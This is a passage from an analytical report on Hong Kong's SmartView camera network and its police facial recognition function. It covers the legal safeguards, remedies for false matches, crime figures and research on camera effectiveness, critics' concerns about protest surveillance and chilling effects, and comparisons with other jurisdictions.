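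A record of everyone who passed the cameras would have the same legitimate aim and would sometimes help, so it would pass the first two steps. The third step would be much harder to pass, because the police already keep the footage for a month and can search it when a crime comes to light. They would have to explain why they also need the faces of people whom nobody suspects for another five months. They could instead keep only confirmed sightings of suspects, or delete unused templates after a few days. At the last step, a court would have to weigh the extra crimes solved against a searchable history of where millions of people had been. The police have published no figures on how many cases such a record would help to solve.

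The outcome would also depend on how strictly the judges applied the third step. In *Hysan* the court accepted that in some areas, such as planning, it should intervene only if a measure is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Privacy would probably call for the stricter standard, but the courts have given the authorities considerable discretion on public order. In December 2020 the Court of Final Appeal upheld a ban on face coverings at public gatherings, including peaceful and lawful ones, after considering the violence of the previous year.

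National security cases would be even harder to win. Under the 2020 security law, courts cannot review decisions of the city's national security committee, and Beijing has the final say on what the law means. A court could therefore give a fuller hearing to a challenge over a search for a robbery suspect than to one over a search for a political activist, although the search for the activist raises more serious questions about civil liberties.

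### Do the police need a judge's permission?

The legislature passed the Interception of Communications and Surveillance Ordinance in August 2006. It requires officers to get authorisation before they tap a phone or use a device for covert surveillance. A judge has to approve the most intrusive operations, such as hiding a camera in someone's home. A police officer of at least senior superintendent rank can approve less intrusive ones, such as some uses of tracking devices. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) notes in its camera guidance that this law, rather than the guidance, regulates covert surveillance by law enforcement agencies.

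Surveillance counts as covert only if it meets three conditions: the target has a reasonable expectation of privacy, the officers act in a way meant to keep the target unaware, and they are likely to obtain private information. Under the law, people have no such expectation for what they do in a public place, apart from words they speak, write or read there. A visible SmartView camera in a street therefore does not meet the first condition, and the police can argue that it also does not meet the second because they put up notices.

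The law makes no exception for facial recognition. If detectives used SmartView to follow a man through the streets for three weeks, they might learn as much as they would from a tracking device in his car, without his knowledge. Under the force's own rules, they would need approval only from an inspector, four ranks below the officer who would have to authorise the tracking device. When legislators wrote the definition in 2006, following someone in public took a team of officers, and the cost limited how often the police did it.

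Some connected cameras may be harder to classify. A shopping mall would probably count as a public place because it is open to everyone, but a lift lobby behind a locked door in a housing block may not. Even in the lobby, a camera that residents can see and know about would be hard to describe as covert, unless the police secretly used it to watch one household.

If the law did apply, it would bring much stronger checks. Officers would have to show that the operation was necessary and proportionate and that it concerned public security or a serious crime. The threshold for a serious crime is not very high, since theft qualifies. But an authorisation lasts at most three months, and a senior judge or retired judge reviews the system and reports on it every year. However, material obtained under an authorisation is entirely exempt from the Privacy Ordinance.

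In national security cases, rules made under the 2020 National Security Law allow the Chief Executive, instead of a judge, to approve intrusive surveillance.

### What can a wrongly identified person do?

Suppose SmartView wrongly matches a woman to a wanted fraudster, and officers arrest her at a station and hold her for three hours before they realise the error. She can sue for false imprisonment, but she will win only if the arrest was unlawful. Officers may arrest someone they reasonably suspect of an offence, even if they are mistaken. Her case would depend on whether a computer match, checked by an officer, was enough for reasonable suspicion. The police have promised to use other investigative methods before acting, and that promise would help her case if they had skipped that step.

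She could also claim compensation under the Privacy Ordinance, which covers injured feelings as well as financial loss. She would have to show that the police broke one of its rules, and a false match alone does not prove this. The second principle requires "all practicable steps" to keep data accurate, not perfect accuracy. She would have a better case if the force had ignored known errors or set the threshold carelessly low, but to prove either she would need technical records that only the police and their supplier hold. The force would also have a defence if it had taken reasonable care. The Commissioner can help with legal advice or representation, particularly if the case raises a question of principle.

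A complaint to the Privacy Commissioner costs less than a lawsuit. If an investigation finds a breach, the Commissioner can order the police to correct it. Breaking a data protection principle is not in itself a crime, but disobeying such an order is, and a first offence carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a HK$50,000 fine. A person can also complain to the police. The force's own complaints office would investigate, and a separate council whose members the Chief Executive appoints would review its findings.

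All of this assumes that she knows what happened. The officers who arrested her might say only that she matched a description. She can ask the police for her data, but they can refuse if answering would hamper the detection of crime, and in some cases they may refuse even to confirm whether they hold any. They must log their reasons for refusing, and the Commissioner may inspect the log. Someone whom detectives investigated because of a false match but never approached would have no reason to ask.

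Nobody appears to have challenged SmartView's facial recognition in court. Anyone seeking judicial review of a government decision normally has to apply promptly and within three months, which would mean by mid-February 2027 if the period runs from the launch. The court can allow more time for a good reason, and someone affected by a later search could try to challenge that search instead.

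## Why do the authorities say they need it, and what do the crime figures show?

The Hong Kong police say facial recognition will help them find people faster, whether a robber or an elderly woman with dementia. Their main evidence is that the SmartView cameras had helped solve 2,192 criminal cases by 31 October 2026. That was 16 days before they switched on facial recognition, so the figure doesn't show how much face searches add to the cameras.

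### What would face searches let the police do?

Speed matters most in the first hours after a crime. A robber who runs into a railway station in Mong Kok could be almost anywhere in the city 40 minutes later, or close to the border with Shenzhen. Without facial recognition, detectives have to find him on one camera, work out which way he went and look for him on the next. If they lose him at an interchange with 30 cameras, one officer would need 30 hours to watch an hour of footage from each at normal speed. Software that recognises his face could find him again in minutes, perhaps before he has sold what he stole or changed his clothes.

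The Security Bureau and the police made a similar argument in their February 2026 funding paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council. They expected AI to help officers find wanted people and vehicles sooner, and to predict "accurately" where a vehicle would be so that officers could intercept it. They also argued that more cameras would have a "strong deterrent effect". As precedents, they listed seven places that have long had public cameras, including mainland China, Britain, Germany and Japan. They mentioned "various studies" to show that these places use cameras, but cited none on whether the cameras had prevented crime.

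Looking for a missing person with dementia is probably the best example of a justified face search. She may not know that she is lost, and the longer she wanders, the more likely she is to be hurt. Her family wants the police to look for her, and a false match does little harm. Senior Superintendent Leung gave this example at the November briefing. In a statement to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, on 18 November, the force added the example of children lost in large crowds. Zhao, who reported the statement, quoted no critic or outside expert.

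Officials also want SmartView to manage crowds, which can become deadly. In Seoul in 2022, 159 people died after a crush in a narrow alley during Halloween celebrations. Officers at police headquarters also used the cameras to follow Super Typhoon Ragasa's impact on the city in September 2025, according to *District governance*. These are good reasons to have cameras and software that counts people, but SmartView had both before November 2026, and officers can see that a crowd is too dense without identifying the people in it.

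The force also told the Global Times that AI would free officers for other police work. The government values the time saved by the whole expansion at HK$19.7 million a year, so this benefit is small unless faster searches also solve more crimes.

### What does national security have to do with it?

Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, told legislators in October 2025 that applying AI to people was "something we must do", Jamaica Observer (2025) reported. In the same story, the police again listed national security first among their reasons for SmartView.

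Preventing terrorism would be the most persuasive reason to use facial recognition. In 2024 a Hong Kong court imposed a sentence of almost 24 years on the leader of a 2019 plot to bomb police officers at a protest. If detectives knew that such a group was about to act but had lost track of its members, few people would object to the police searching for their faces near the likely target. A single success could save many lives, so the police would not need many such cases to justify the technology.

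Officials have not made the national security argument in any detail. In the funding paper, they mentioned national security only once, to explain why they wanted to choose a supplier without an open tender. They listed the expected benefits as preventing crime, investigating it more efficiently and managing public events. The police named national security as a purpose again in their November statement, but gave no example of a case.

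No official appears to have explained publicly which national security cases would require a face search. The police could describe the kinds of case without revealing an investigation, as they do for robberies. This matters because national security offences range from bombings to political speech, and the need to find a bomber does not justify tracking someone who has published an article.

National security cases are also rare. The police's national security department had arrested 385 people by the end of 2025 and charged more than half of them, according to the government news item *Crime rate drops 5.9% in 2025* (2026). That is about six arrests a month since the first security law took effect in mid-2020. National security can therefore account for only a small part of SmartView's everyday work, unless the police also use the cameras to watch people they never arrest.

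### What happened in the October trial?

The police have described two successes from their tests of facial recognition. According to *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入*, they found the missing care-home resident, a person in their eighties, within an hour and a half of the person being reported missing. They also arrested the robbery suspect mentioned by 森焱. The published accounts do not give the date or place of the robbery, or the length of the search for the suspect.

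An hour and a half is fast for finding one person in a city of 7.5 million, but the police have not said how long such searches usually take without facial recognition. Some people with dementia turn up quickly because a neighbour recognises them or they walk to a former home. To measure the benefit, the police would have to compare many searches using the software with similar ones without it.

The authorities also chose which cases to publicise. The force does not seem to have published the number of searches, so the two successes could have come from two searches or from 200. For now, the trial supports only the claim that the system can sometimes find the right person on Hong Kong's streets.

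### How many cases do the police credit to SmartView?

Since 2025, officials have announced running totals, all counted from the start of the programme in 2024. The first in the table comes from an interview with Tang, reported in The Standard's *Facial recognition coming to Hong Kong streets as police expand surveillance network*.

| Total up to | Cases | Arrests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | more than 300 | nearly 600 | The Standard |
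| July 2025 | 351 | 628 | Police |
| Early October 2025 | more than 400 | 787 | Jamaica Observer |
| Mid-October 2025 | more than 480 | more than 840 | *District governance* |
| End of 2025 | about 750 | 1,300 | The Standard |
| January 2026 | 899 | not given | Hong Kong Legislative Council |
| 31 October 2026 | 2,192 | 2,831 | Wen Wei Po |

All these totals predate the launch of facial recognition. The last one may include the robbery arrest from the trial, but even a few dozen such arrests would hardly change it. Officers solved nearly all these cases by watching ordinary footage and using number plate reading. The totals are good evidence that detectives find SmartView useful, but they don't prove that the police needed facial recognition, because officers solved so many cases without it.

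SmartView helped with an average of 41 cases a month from April 2024 to January 2026, and 144 a month from February to October 2026. The network was small for much of the first period. It had only 15 police cameras in July 2024 and didn't reach about 11,000 cameras until the end of 2025. By the second period, officers had also had time to learn how to use it.

The totals suggest that most of this acceleration happened in late 2025. If the figure of about 750 cases covers the period to the end of December, SmartView helped with roughly 150 cases in January 2026, and the monthly average has not risen since. One possible reason is that the network has barely grown, as newspapers were still reporting "more than 10,000" cameras in November. Another is that the police put the first cameras where they expected them to be most useful, and later ones help with fewer cases. In that case, a network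 of 60,000 cameras would help with far fewer than five times as many cases. The police could settle the question by publishing the number of cameras and cases each month.

Arrests have grown more slowly than cases. Until the end of 2025 there were about 1.7 arrests for each case, but since then there has been about one. Perhaps detectives first used the system mainly for robberies and fights involving several people, and now use it for everyday offences too. The police may also have changed how they count.

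### What does it mean that SmartView "assisted"?

A robbery in June 2026 shows how the cameras can help police. Two men posing as customers entered a hair salon in Sai Wan, in the west of Hong Kong Island, at 4.20 p.m. They attacked the owner and took his gold necklace, worth HK$12,000. Detectives checked a large amount of footage, including SmartView's, and traced the men to a goldsmith's shop in Sham Shui Po, across the harbour, where they had sold the necklace. Officers arrested both men in Sha Tin at about 10 p.m., according to 香港文匯網's *（有片）西環髮廊店主遇劫 「銳眼」助攻警6小時閃電拘兩賊* (2026).

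The police solved this case in less than six hours without the official facial recognition function. SmartView clearly helped, but it was one of several sources of footage, and the report does not make clear which camera provided the decisive lead. Without SmartView, the detectives might have lost the trail, or they might have made the same arrests a day later with footage from shops and railway stations, and the case would count as "assisted" either way.

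The police do not appear to have published a definition of the word. It could cover both a murder they would never have solved without SmartView and a theft in which the footage only confirmed a witness's account. The offences vary widely too. Wen Wei Po mentioned murder, robbery and wounding, while unwire.hk, the technology site that published 森焱's report, reported a January case in which officers used SmartView footage to arrest a man in Kwun Tong for riding an electric bike with a toy number plate.

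In other cases the police follow the car instead of the person. Shortly before the launch, they arrested a man over burglaries at two village houses in Pat Heung after finding a suspicious vehicle through SmartView, according to a headline in 星島日報. A face search would add little if the driver never got out of the car near a camera.

The figures would be more useful if they separated cases in which SmartView provided the first lead from those in which it only supplied supporting evidence. Detectives could record this when they close a case. They could also record whether they used facial recognition, so that the public could see what the new function adds.

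### Are the police solving more crimes?

Hong Kong recorded 89,137 crimes in 2025, according to the government's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025*. The police detected 30.3 per cent of them, or about 27,000. A "detected" crime is roughly one the police have solved, for example by charging a suspect. About 750 cases had been credited to SmartView by the end of 2025. Even if all of them fell in that year, they would make up less than 3 per cent of detected crimes.

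The share has since grown. At 144 cases a month, SmartView would help with about 1,700 a year, or some 6 per cent of detected crimes. Street cameras can do little about most fraud, which often takes place online or by phone. The Standard's *Hong Kong crime drops 59pc in 2025* (the headline should say 5.9pc) reported more than 43,000 fraud cases. Excluding fraud, the share rises to about 8 per cent, assuming that the police still solve other crimes at the same rate as in 2023. That is a substantial contribution for a young programme, though most detected crimes still don't involve it.

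Commissioner Chow said just before the launch that SmartView had greatly increased the detection rate, 星島日報 reported. The detection rate for all crime hasn't risen. It was 31.1 per cent in 2023, the last full year before SmartView, according to the Security Bureau's *Law and Order*, and it was about the same in 2024 as in 2025.

But the overall rate is a poor test of the cameras. If SmartView had helped police solve 750 crimes in 2025 that would otherwise have gone unsolved, the rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. A small change in the amount of fraud could easily hide that increase.

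Chow may have been thinking of street crime, for which the police have published more favourable figures. After SmartView began, the share of cases the police solved rose by between 2.5 and 22.8 percentage points for several kinds of street crime, according to *Crime rate drops 5.9% in 2025*. These figures are the strongest official evidence that the cameras help solve crimes. An increase of 22.8 points would mean solving, say, 53 out of 100 cases instead of 30, while 2.5 points could be ordinary variation from year to year. The announcement does not match the figures to particular crimes or places, so outsiders can't tell whether large or small gains were more typical.

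### Did the cameras make crime fall?

The same announcement credits SmartView with falls of 3.1 to 71.8 per cent in street crime. The higher figure could describe a very small number of crimes. A fall from 39 cases to 11, for instance, is 71.8 per cent.

The police put the first cameras in places with a lot of crime, so only comparing crime there before and after is misleading. Some streets have an unusually bad year because one gang is active there or by chance, and crime would probably fall the next year even without cameras. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To allow for it, the police would have to compare these streets with others that had equally bad records but no new cameras.

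Crime also fell across the city in 2025, by 5.9 per cent overall and by 15.9 per cent for violent crime. Rape, blackmail and fraud all fell, and street cameras can hardly have affected these much, so there must have been other causes. Cases of missing motor vehicles increased, although SmartView reads number plates. Homicide and serious drug offences also increased.

Burglary fell by a third in 2025, to 816 cases, but it is hard to credit the fall to any one programme. The police expanded SmartView that year, and they had also begun using drones against burglars on high-risk days during long holidays. They attributed falls of 23.9 to 50 per cent in holiday burglaries to the drones. Both programmes may have helped, but the police can't credit the same prevented burglary to both.

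Chow also pointed out that Hong Kong had no robberies in September 2026. There were 66 in 2025, a record low and 26.7 per cent fewer than the year before. If the number fell by the same proportion in 2026, there would be about four a month. If robberies occur independently at that rate, a year has about a one in five chance of including at least one month without any. September's result is good news, but not so unusual that cameras must be the explanation. It also came before the October trial, so it is not evidence for facial recognition.

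### What do controlled studies find about cameras?

Researchers elsewhere have dealt with some of these problems by comparing places with cameras to similar places without them. The criminologists Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of such studies in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019). They combined the results of 76 evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with the control areas.

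Crime fell by 37 per cent in car parks, where the effect was largest, and by 12 per cent in residential areas. Vehicle and property crime fell, but there was no significant effect on violent crime. If Hong Kong's cameras work about as well as the average scheme, they should prevent some thefts, but not nearly enough to produce a 71.8 per cent fall.

Schemes in which operators actively watched the pictures did better than those that only recorded them. This gives some support to the police's hopes for AI, because software can monitor thousands of live pictures. However, those operators were looking for trouble as it developed, while officers use a face search to find someone they have already chosen. The finding is more relevant to software that detects fights or dangerous crowds.

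In *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2015), the economist Mikael Priks used the gradual installation of cameras in Stockholm's underground stations to estimate their effect. He found that crime fell by about 25 per cent at stations in the city centre, though some of it moved to the surrounding area. If cameras also displace crime in Hong Kong, police figures for the streets with cameras will overstate the benefit to the city as a whole.

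There is also good evidence that footage helps detectives. In *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (2017), the criminologist Matthew Ashby examined about 250,000 crimes on Britain's railways. Footage was available in 45 per cent of cases and useful to investigators in 29 per cent. For almost every type of offence, the police were more likely to solve the crime when they had useful footage. This could be partly because detectives look harder for footage in cases they already expect to solve, but Ashby took account of other features of the crimes, and it makes sense that footage would help investigations.

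So the official case for cameras is reasonable, and stronger for solving crimes than for preventing them.

### Does facial recognition reduce crime?

Much less research exists on facial recognition. The criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues studied 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024). After police adopted the technology, rates of homicide and other serious violence fell relative to cities whose police had not yet adopted it.

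This is encouraging for the Hong Kong police, but it is one study, and the cities were not chosen at random. A police force that buys facial recognition may also hire analysts or improve its detective work at the same time, which would make the software look more effective than it is. American forces have also mostly used the technology to identify unknown suspects by comparing their pictures with arrest photographs, whereas SmartView searches the city's cameras for known faces.

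London's live cameras are closer to SmartView's real-time alerts. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with them in a year, so the cameras do find wanted people. But the arrest count doesn't show how many of those people officers would have caught anyway, or whether the cameras reduced crime.

Hong Kong could produce better evidence itself. The police already have to choose which investigations get facial recognition because computing power is limited. When they can run it for only one of two similar robberies, they could pick one at random and later compare how often, and how quickly, they solved each group of cases. In urgent cases, such as a missing person with dementia, they should use the system without random selection and record how they found the person. They could also compare streets that have cameras with similar streets still waiting for them, but that will become harder as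 the network approaches 60,000 cameras in 2028 and fewer streets remain without one.

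## What do critics object to, and how do the authorities answer?

Critics of SmartView mostly worry about how the police could use it in a city that punishes some political speech. Few of them deny that cameras help catch robbers. The critics who are named raised their objections before the launch, and the authorities have answered many of those objections only in general terms.

### Who criticised the launch?

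News reports of the launch on 16 November 2026 name hardly any critics. Blick's *À Hong Kong, l’IA scrute les visages dans l’espace public* (2026), another version of the Agence France-Presse report, says that China's use of AI in surveillance worries international human rights organisations, but quotes no reaction to SmartView. Nieuws.nl called the programme's name a euphemism. Two days later, Zhao presented the police statement as a response to "public concerns about data security" but did not say who had raised them.

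No human rights organisation, foreign government, exile group or legislator seems to have made a widely reported statement about the launch itself. Some may well have objected without news agencies reporting it.

In October 2024, while the police were installing their first 2,000 cameras, Steve Tsang, director of the SOAS China Institute in London, told CNN that the cameras could serve political repression if the police used them under the national security law. He expected policing in Hong Kong to move closer to mainland practice unless the police promised not to use the cameras that way. Samantha Hoffman of the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, told CNN that Britain and the United States also had problems with such technology, but she thought the difference lay in the system of government and in how the Communist Party uses the law to stay in power.

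Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (June 2026) argued that Beijing had restructured the city's government to answer to the party leadership instead of to residents. If that is right, residents have little power to remove officials who misuse the cameras.

More surprisingly, Zhou wrote on 18 October 2026 in Guancha, a mainland news site that usually supports Beijing, that SmartView was crossing "an important line" by moving into private malls. Zhou argued that live pictures and facial recognition could in theory show the police where a wanted person is now, as well as where that person was yesterday. Zhou added that Hong Kong had not yet built such a network.

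### Could the police use it to identify protesters?

The police don't appear to have ruled this out. Their stated purposes include national security and public order, and some security offences are visible on camera. In June 2024 officers arrested Chu Kai-pong at a railway station for wearing a T-shirt with a slogan from the 2019 protests. He pleaded guilty to sedition, and a court sentenced him to 14 months in prison. There is no suggestion that SmartView played a part, but the case shows that wearing a slogan in public can be enough to commit a security offence.

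The functions the police have described start with a known face. Officers could use them to find out whether a particular activist attended a vigil, or to receive an alert when she arrived. To identify strangers in a crowd, they would need to compare the strangers' faces with named photographs. The Immigration Department has photographs of identity card holders, but no official has said that SmartView can search them.

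The police could identify a stranger without such a collection, though it would take longer. An officer could pick a face from vigil footage and search other cameras for it until he found the person entering a railway station or a block of flats. He might then get a name from travel records or the building's staff. Officers could also wait for the person and ask to see an identity card, which adults in Hong Kong must carry.

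Covering one's face to avoid this is risky, because the ban on face coverings that the Court of Final Appeal upheld in 2020 extends to lawful gatherings. The police have also shown that they want to know who attends a protest. In March 2023 they allowed a small march in Tseung Kwan O against a land reclamation plan, the first march they had authorised in several years. They limited it to 100 people, banned masks and made the marchers wear numbered tags around their necks.

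Police elsewhere have used facial recognition against peaceful protesters. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Officers found him within days and arrested him at a metro station, and a court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. The judges had to infer that the police had used facial recognition, partly because Russia offered no other explanation for how quickly officers had identified him. A protester in Hong Kong could find it just as hard to prove that the police had used facial recognition to search for her.

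Hong Kong's government usually answers criticism of the security laws by saying that they target a tiny minority. The arrest figures give this some support, since the national security police had arrested 385 people by the end of 2025, or about one in 20,000 residents. In response to criticism of SmartView, officials point to the police force's own approval rules.

These replies make mass arrests of peaceful protesters look unlikely, but they do not address the fears that CNN reported in 2024. Tsang asked for an assurance that the police would not use the cameras for political repression. The police could promise, for example, never to run a face search on a lawful gathering unless they were looking for a named suspect in a violent crime. They do not seem to have made any such promise.

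### Does the fear of recognition keep people from lawful activity?

A person who might be recognised at a meeting may stay at home, even if the police never search for her. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to observe because people who stay away leave no record of why.

*天羅地網* (2019), a feature in the Chinese edition of Bloomberg Businessweek, offers anecdotal evidence. It describes a protester, V.S., preparing for a march in Kwun Tong. He pulled a dark green hood over his whole face, put on goggles covered with cellophane, and wrapped his shoes and backpack in silver tape. He was afraid of the cameras on the smart lampposts, which the government said could not recognise faces. He still went, but a less determined person might have stayed home.

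Researchers have measured the effect of other kinds of surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism over 32 months. In June 2013, midway through that period, Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. Views then fell by at least a fifth, although reading the articles was legal. Penney could not ask readers why they had stopped, but fear is a plausible explanation because the drop was sudden and views of less sensitive articles did not fall similarly.

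*Under Surveillance* (2016), by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, reports an experiment with 255 people. She reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government monitors online activity. Everyone then read an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and said whether they would be willing to comment. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them. This effect appeared mainly among those who thought the monitoring was justified. So even if most Hong Kong residents support the cameras, some supporters may still become more cautious about what they say.

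For *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2023), Mona Wang and Jonathan Mayer collected 7 million tweets by Hong Kong users and compared the users' behaviour before and after the 2020 security law with that of a random control group. Hong Kong users were over a third more likely to delete or restrict their accounts and more than twice as likely to delete old posts. They also wrote less about politically sensitive topics. This is good evidence that the law made many residents more careful, but the study did not measure the effect of cameras.

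The closest study to SmartView is about mainland China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues matched more than 9,000 episodes of unrest, some of them violent, with almost 3 million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest. The economists used the weather to estimate the effect on later protests, since people protest more on fine days. In places that had bought more of the technology, good weather led to a smaller increase in unrest. They could not separate people who stayed home out of fear from those the police had already detained.

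In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises the mayor, published a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners about live facial recognition. Of those aged 16 to 24, 38 per cent said they would stay away from events where the police were using it. The share who would actually stay away could be much lower, because people do not always do what they tell a pollster.

Officials have not addressed this objection directly. Chow hopes the new function will deter robbers, who will expect the police to find them, but a law-abiding critic of the government may also expect to be found. Unlike a robber, who knows that robbery is illegal, the critic may not know which slogans or meetings the authorities will treat as a security offence, and so has a reason to avoid even lawful activities.

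Together, the studies indicate that some chilling effect in Hong Kong is likely, but they don't show how large it is. It may be small compared with the effect of the security laws. There appears to be no study of how SmartView affects lawful activity.

### Will the police use it for lesser matters?

A system built for serious cases can acquire other uses one at a time, each of which seems reasonable. The network has already grown beyond its early description. In February 2024 the then commissioner, Raymond Siu, said the police system would be independent of other government bodies' cameras, such as the Housing Department's, according to Lo. The police have since connected more cameras from other bodies than they have installed themselves, and the network now includes the public housing estates.

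Siu may have been describing only the first phase, so this wasn't necessarily a broken promise. But it does show that an official's description of the system is a poor guide to what it will do two years later.

Singapore, which the Hong Kong police cite as a model for their cameras, had a clearer case of data being used beyond its promised purpose. In 2020 its government introduced TraceTogether, a contact-tracing programme, and promised to use the data only to fight Covid-19. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime.

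Hong Kong's published rules do not specify how serious a case must be before police can run a face search. Officials rely instead on the force's internal necessity test and on Chow's assurance, quoted by 星島日報, that officers may not use the system casually.

Those internal rules may well prevent trivial searches now, while computing power is scarce and the public is paying attention. But the police could relax them later without asking the legislature or telling anyone. With a list of offences written into law, as in Singapore, the authorities could still widen the system's use, but they would have to do it in public.

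Critics object to the way the police can decide on new uses, and the official replies do not address this. Not every new use would be bad, and many residents would probably welcome some, such as face searches for hit-and-run drivers.

### Why do critics want supervision from outside the police?

Police officers approve the searches, review the matches and check the logs. Critics point out that these officers have an interest in solving the case and protecting the force's reputation. In slides from around the time of the lamppost controversy, the city's regulator, the Privacy Commissioner's office (PCPD), listed "misuse by law enforcement agencies" among the risks of facial recognition, along with misidentification, bias and a lack of regulation.

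According to Ma, Tang promised in July 2024 that officers would retrieve footage only for a justified reason and with the approval of "senior police officers". The rule for face searches is weaker than Tang's words suggested, because it lets an inspector give approval, and few people would call an inspector senior. Yet face searches intrude more on privacy than viewing footage does.

The police reply that they consulted the Privacy Commissioner and their own lawyers. They also asked an outside body to review the connection of mall cameras, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*. This answers the complaint that nobody outside the force has examined the system, but an advance review of the design can't uncover later misuse.

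Requiring a judge's approval would slow down urgent searches, which is a serious drawback when an elderly person is missing on a cold night. In an emergency, Hong Kong's law on covert surveillance already lets the head of a department authorise an operation that would normally need a judge's approval. Officers then have 48 hours to ask a judge to confirm it. The legislature could adopt the same procedure for face searches, with an exception for missing people whose families have agreed.

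The workload could be manageable. SmartView helped with about 144 cases a month in 2026. If each had involved one face search, a judge would have had about five a day to consider. One case can require many searches, so the real number could be much higher. In that case, an independent reviewer could check a random sample.

Critics also object that the police publish no error figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards work. Chow has answered only that technical details would help offenders. The police might also be withholding their supplier's name to protect its employees, which would be a good reason. In August 2019 a local company pulled out of the smart lamppost programme after accusations of surveillance and threats against its staff, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Smart lampposts*.

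### Is Hong Kong copying the mainland?

Chow has accepted part of this comparison. In February 2026 he was asked whether Hong Kong wanted to imitate mainland cities, where there seem to be cameras at almost every other step. According to The Standard, Chow confirmed that such coverage was the target and said, "The more cameras, the better." He believed a comprehensive network would give the public more security and peace of mind.

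The plans so far are much more modest than that remark. The 60,000 cameras due in 2028 would be about eight for every 1,000 residents. Spread evenly along the city's roughly 2,200 kilometres of public roads, they would be about 37 metres apart, but many will be inside stations, malls and housing estates.

Officials also reply that many other places use facial recognition, and they are right that it is not unique to mainland China. In October 2025, PhilSTAR Life published an Agence France-Presse report on Hong Kong's plans in which the critics were talking about Britain.

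But Tsang and Hoffman objected to the laws and the government behind the cameras, so the technology's popularity elsewhere doesn't answer their objection. London residents can vote out the mayor who oversees their police, and newspapers and campaign groups there can criticize the cameras without fear of a sedition charge. Hong Kong's officials have not explained what would replace those checks.

### What do supporters say?

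Supporters see the cameras as a way to protect ordinary people. They think someone who has done nothing wrong loses very little when software scans her face and finds no match, while a robbery victim or the family of a missing grandmother gains a great deal.

Supporters can also point out that officers already search footage by eye, and few people object when a detective recognises a robber on a recording. If that search is legitimate, they may argue, the police should be allowed to do it faster with software. This is a good argument for searches in individual cases, but it is less convincing for searches on a scale that no team of detectives could manage.

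The legislature and, according to the police, mall owners have backed the expansion, but their support leaves open what residents think.

Many residents probably do support some uses. In the London survey, 57 per cent thought it acceptable for the police to use live facial recognition, and 83 per cent did when it was used to find serious offenders. Hong Kong residents could be more favourable, because they are used to a low crime rate and value it, or less favourable, because many remember 2019. The London answers also suggest that support would depend on whether a pollster asked about robbers, shoplifters or protesters.

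### Why is local opinion hard to measure?

No opinion poll on SmartView's face searches appears to exist. The city's best-known independent pollster, the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute, used to publish regular surveys on politics and trust in the government. In January 2025 national security police searched its office and questioned its head, Robert Chung, about a wanted former colleague who was living abroad. The institute suspended all its self-funded research the following month.

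Many of the groups that would once have organised opposition have closed. The Civil Human Rights Front, which arranged the largest marches of 2019, disbanded in 2021. Amnesty International closed its Hong Kong offices the same year, citing the security law. The League of Social Democrats, a small party known for street protests, dissolved in June 2025. Members of the Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted in December 2025 to dissolve it.

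The critics of the 2019 lampposts can no longer lead a campaign in the city either. Charles Mok, who called for a public consultation as a legislator, left the legislature in 2020 and moved to the United States. Joshua Wong asked whether the government would promise "never" to add facial recognition. In 2024, a court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison for his part in an unofficial primary election.

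The legislature has had no organised opposition since Beijing changed the election rules. If there had been one, its members might have asked for the error rate or for a ban on political uses during the March 2026 budget review, and the police would have had to answer or refuse in public.

Some criticism is still possible. Under the 2024 security law, pointing out the government's mistakes in order to improve matters is not sedition, and local journalists still report on the cameras and question the police about them. But critics have to guess how the authorities will judge their intentions, so the lack of loud opposition in November 2026 is weak evidence that people agree with the system. Nor is it evidence of hidden outrage, since people who approve of the cameras or don't care about them also have no reason to protest.

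A pollster could reduce the problem with a list experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry that the police could use facial recognition for political purposes." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no respondent has had to say whether they do.

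Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method on the mainland in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019) and found that direct questions exaggerated support for the government by about 25 percentage points. Hong Kong may differ, and the method needs a large sample because its estimates are imprecise. But the result is a reason to be careful with any ordinary poll that finds strong support for SmartView, particularly one the government commissions.

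## How do Hong Kong's rules compare with those of mainland China, Britain and the European Union?

Hong Kong officials often answer critics of SmartView by saying that other places have similar systems. This is true of street cameras, which are common around the world. It is a weaker defence of facial recognition, because places with street cameras don't necessarily use them to search for faces, and some that allow such searches limit them by law.

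### Which places on the government's list search for faces?

The seven precedents in the February 2026 paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council were mainland China, Macao, Britain, Germany, Australia, Singapore and Japan. The passage is only about cameras, so it doesn't show that police in those places also search for faces.

At least four of the seven use facial recognition in some form. Mainland police use it on a large scale, and British police mostly use live searches at chosen places for a few hours at a time. In Germany, police in Frankfurt began live searches near the main railway station in July 2025. They need a judge's order and may look only for a few kinds of people, such as missing persons and suspected terrorists. Japanese police compare pictures of unknown suspects with a database of arrest photographs, which can identify a suspect but doesn't track anyone through the streets.

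### How do police on the mainland use it?

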